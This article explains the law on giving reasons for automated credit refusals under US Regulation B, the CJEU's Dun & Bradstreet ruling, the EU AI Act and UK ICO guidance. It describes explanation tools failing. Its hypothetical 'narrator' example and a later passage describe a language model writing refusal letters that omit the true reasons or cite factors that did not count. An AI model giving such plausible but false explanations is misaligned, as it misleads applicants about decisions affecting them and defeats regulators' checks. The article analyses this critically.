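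Both methods also assume that each factor has its own points, but a neural network doesn't assign points to factors. Even the two-point bonus for having both an income and a settled address, which complicated the SHAP scores earlier, belongs to neither factor alone. A lender with such a model needs an explanation method to divide the score among the factors, and a language model can add errors of its own by misreading the result.

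A lawful notice for the original applicant could read "missed payments; income". A narrator might instead write, "You have lived at your address for only a year, which suggests that your circumstances are still unsettled." This explanation is fluent, states her time at the address correctly, and names a factor that the formula uses, but it omits both principal reasons. Her year at the address also raised her score, and it matched the average for applicants just above the cut-off.

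The rule covers reasons a lender would rather not give. If a neural network took three points off for a foreign surname, a notice that listed only missed payments and income would not meet the requirement, even if nobody at the lender knew about the deduction.

### What remains in force in the United States

The CFPB published a circular in 2022 on refusals based on complex algorithms, and another in 2023 on the proper use of the regulation's sample notices. It withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents that the Bureau decided should not be enforced while it reviews them. The withdrawal is not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*.

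The withdrawal removed guidance about Regulation B but left the regulation in place. Lenders must still give accurate principal reasons, and the official interpretation makes no exception for complex models. The CFPB did amend the regulation in April 2026, effective July 21. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal. One eliminates the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that harmed a protected group. Statistics about many decisions may now count for less under Regulation B, which makes the accuracy of individual reasons more important.

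### A phone contract for €10 a month

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally.

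An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this didn't let her understand how the agency had arrived at the score. When she tried to enforce the ruling, a court in Vienna noticed a more serious problem. The information she had received, including the score, showed very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

In the loan example, the refused applicant could detect a false claim of equal weighting if she knew the cut-off. With every weight set to 1, she would score 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, and the lender would have approved her. But if she had missed three payments, equal weights would give −1, and the false claim would be consistent with the refusal.

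An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to receive what she needed to check the agency's account: the personal data used, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court reasoned that if people had no way to check the information, a company could give incorrect information and the right would be worthless.

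The CJEU held that CK has a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It did not adopt the expert's list. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. CK must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, and the system's complexity does not excuse the agency from explaining it. If the agency considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much of it CK can see.

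The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible reconstruction. The judges also held that the agency must explain how the actual profiling reached its result, so repeating the account of equal weighting wouldn't be enough.

The case is evidence that, in a system in real use, a company's account of a credit decision may not match the decision. However, the mismatch was the Vienna court's observation, and the CJEU does not settle the facts of such disputes. The judgment reports no technical test of the scoring system and does not suggest that a language model wrote the agency's account. The SHAP narratives with reversed signs came from experiments on research data sets. Neither the case nor those experiments can show how often real refusal letters give false reasons.

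The right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, but a credit agency can't avoid it just because another company makes the final decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* reports that an earlier judgment about the German agency SCHUFA covers scores on which a third party "draws strongly". The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, but they were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

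### Procedure and cause

A sentence that sets out the loan formula describes the procedure, and the lender could send it to every applicant. "Missed payments were the main reason" gives the cause of one refusal but leaves out how the formula works. Regulation B requires only the second kind of statement. The CJEU's wording starts from the procedure, but the judges also recognised a right to an explanation of the result, so sending every applicant the same sentence would probably not satisfy them.

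The court's suggestion combines the two. In both the judgment and its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it proposed telling people how far different data would have changed the result. The lender could write, "With an income of 2.5, you would have got the loan."

Such a statement can be true and still hide a cause. Suppose an applicant has an income of 2.5, two missed payments and one year at her address, but the lender deducts three points for her foreign surname. "With an income of 4, you would have got the loan" is correct, but she would also have got it on her current income if she had a different surname. The requirement to make clear which of her data the lender used should reveal the use of her surname, if the lender knows the system uses it.

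### The right to explanation in the AI Act

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act covers decisions an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system, so it can apply even when a loan officer has the final say. The person affected can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. An officer who followed the system's recommendation might sincerely give reasons that had little to do with her choice, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did.

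It is uncertain whether a refused applicant can use this right yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change the wording of Article 86. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act generally applies from August 2, 2026, and the chapter containing Article 86 is not postponed. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed until December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, which the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists among those affected.

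A lender could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system in the legal sense until then. The law firm Reed Smith doesn't mention Article 86 in its overview of what took effect in August, *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026). The right probably already exists in law but may be of little use to a loan applicant before December 2027.

### British guidance

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and changed it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act allows solely automated decisions in more situations. Organisations must still tell people about significant decisions of this kind and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, says in *What goes into an explanation?* that all the Act's data protection provisions are now in force.

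The ICO's guidance distinguishes process-based explanations, which cover how an organisation designed and governed its system, from outcome-based ones, which cover a particular result. The lender might give a process-based explanation by saying that it tested its formula for bias and reviews it every year, but the applicant would learn even less about the refusal from this than from the formula. For an outcome-based explanation, the ICO asks organisations to work out which components of the model produced the result, translate them into everyday language, and clarify how a statistical result applies to the person concerned. If a human made the decision with the system's help, the organisation should explain that person's judgement too.

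In its guidance, the ICO also asks organisations whether the extra tools they use to explain a complex model are good enough to give accurate information about its logic. Organisations that use SHAP narratives therefore need to check the SHAP scores as well as the prose. Less helpfully, the ICO describes the main aim of an explanation as justifying the result to the person affected. A language model instructed to justify a refusal may cite any fact that supports it, even one that did not contribute to the score.

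### How approximate a reason can be

If the law required complete explanations, lenders that use neural networks would have to send applicants lists of weights that nobody could use, or give up those models. Requiring only the principal reasons or a concise account avoids this. An applicant who learns that missed payments were the main factor can check her bank records, even if the letter omits a half-point deduction for something else.

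But Chung and colleagues warn that accepting approximate explanations could reduce compliance to "box-ticking". There are many methods for estimating which inputs mattered, so a lender could pick whichever one produced the least embarrassing reasons, and even the best methods often give wrong or misleading answers. Chung and colleagues read the American rule as excluding any system whose primary factors the lender can't isolate, so the lender would have to replace such a system with a simpler model. The reasons would then be more reliable, but the simpler model might also refuse some people whom the complex one would correctly have approved.

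Naming a factor that the model didn't use is a more serious error than leaving out a minor one, because it gives the applicant false information. One version of SHAP counted an applicant's district against her, although the formula used only income. A notice based on that result would break the American rule, which requires the reasons to relate only to factors that the system actually scored.

Each applicant has her own right to reasons, so high average accuracy isn't enough. If a method finds the principal reasons for 97 of 100 refused applicants, the other three receive false ones and can't tell this from the letter. But the lender can check by changing each stated factor to the comparison group's average, running the model again, and seeing whether the score rises by roughly the amount claimed. This check would miss any effect of the surname unless the lender changed that too.
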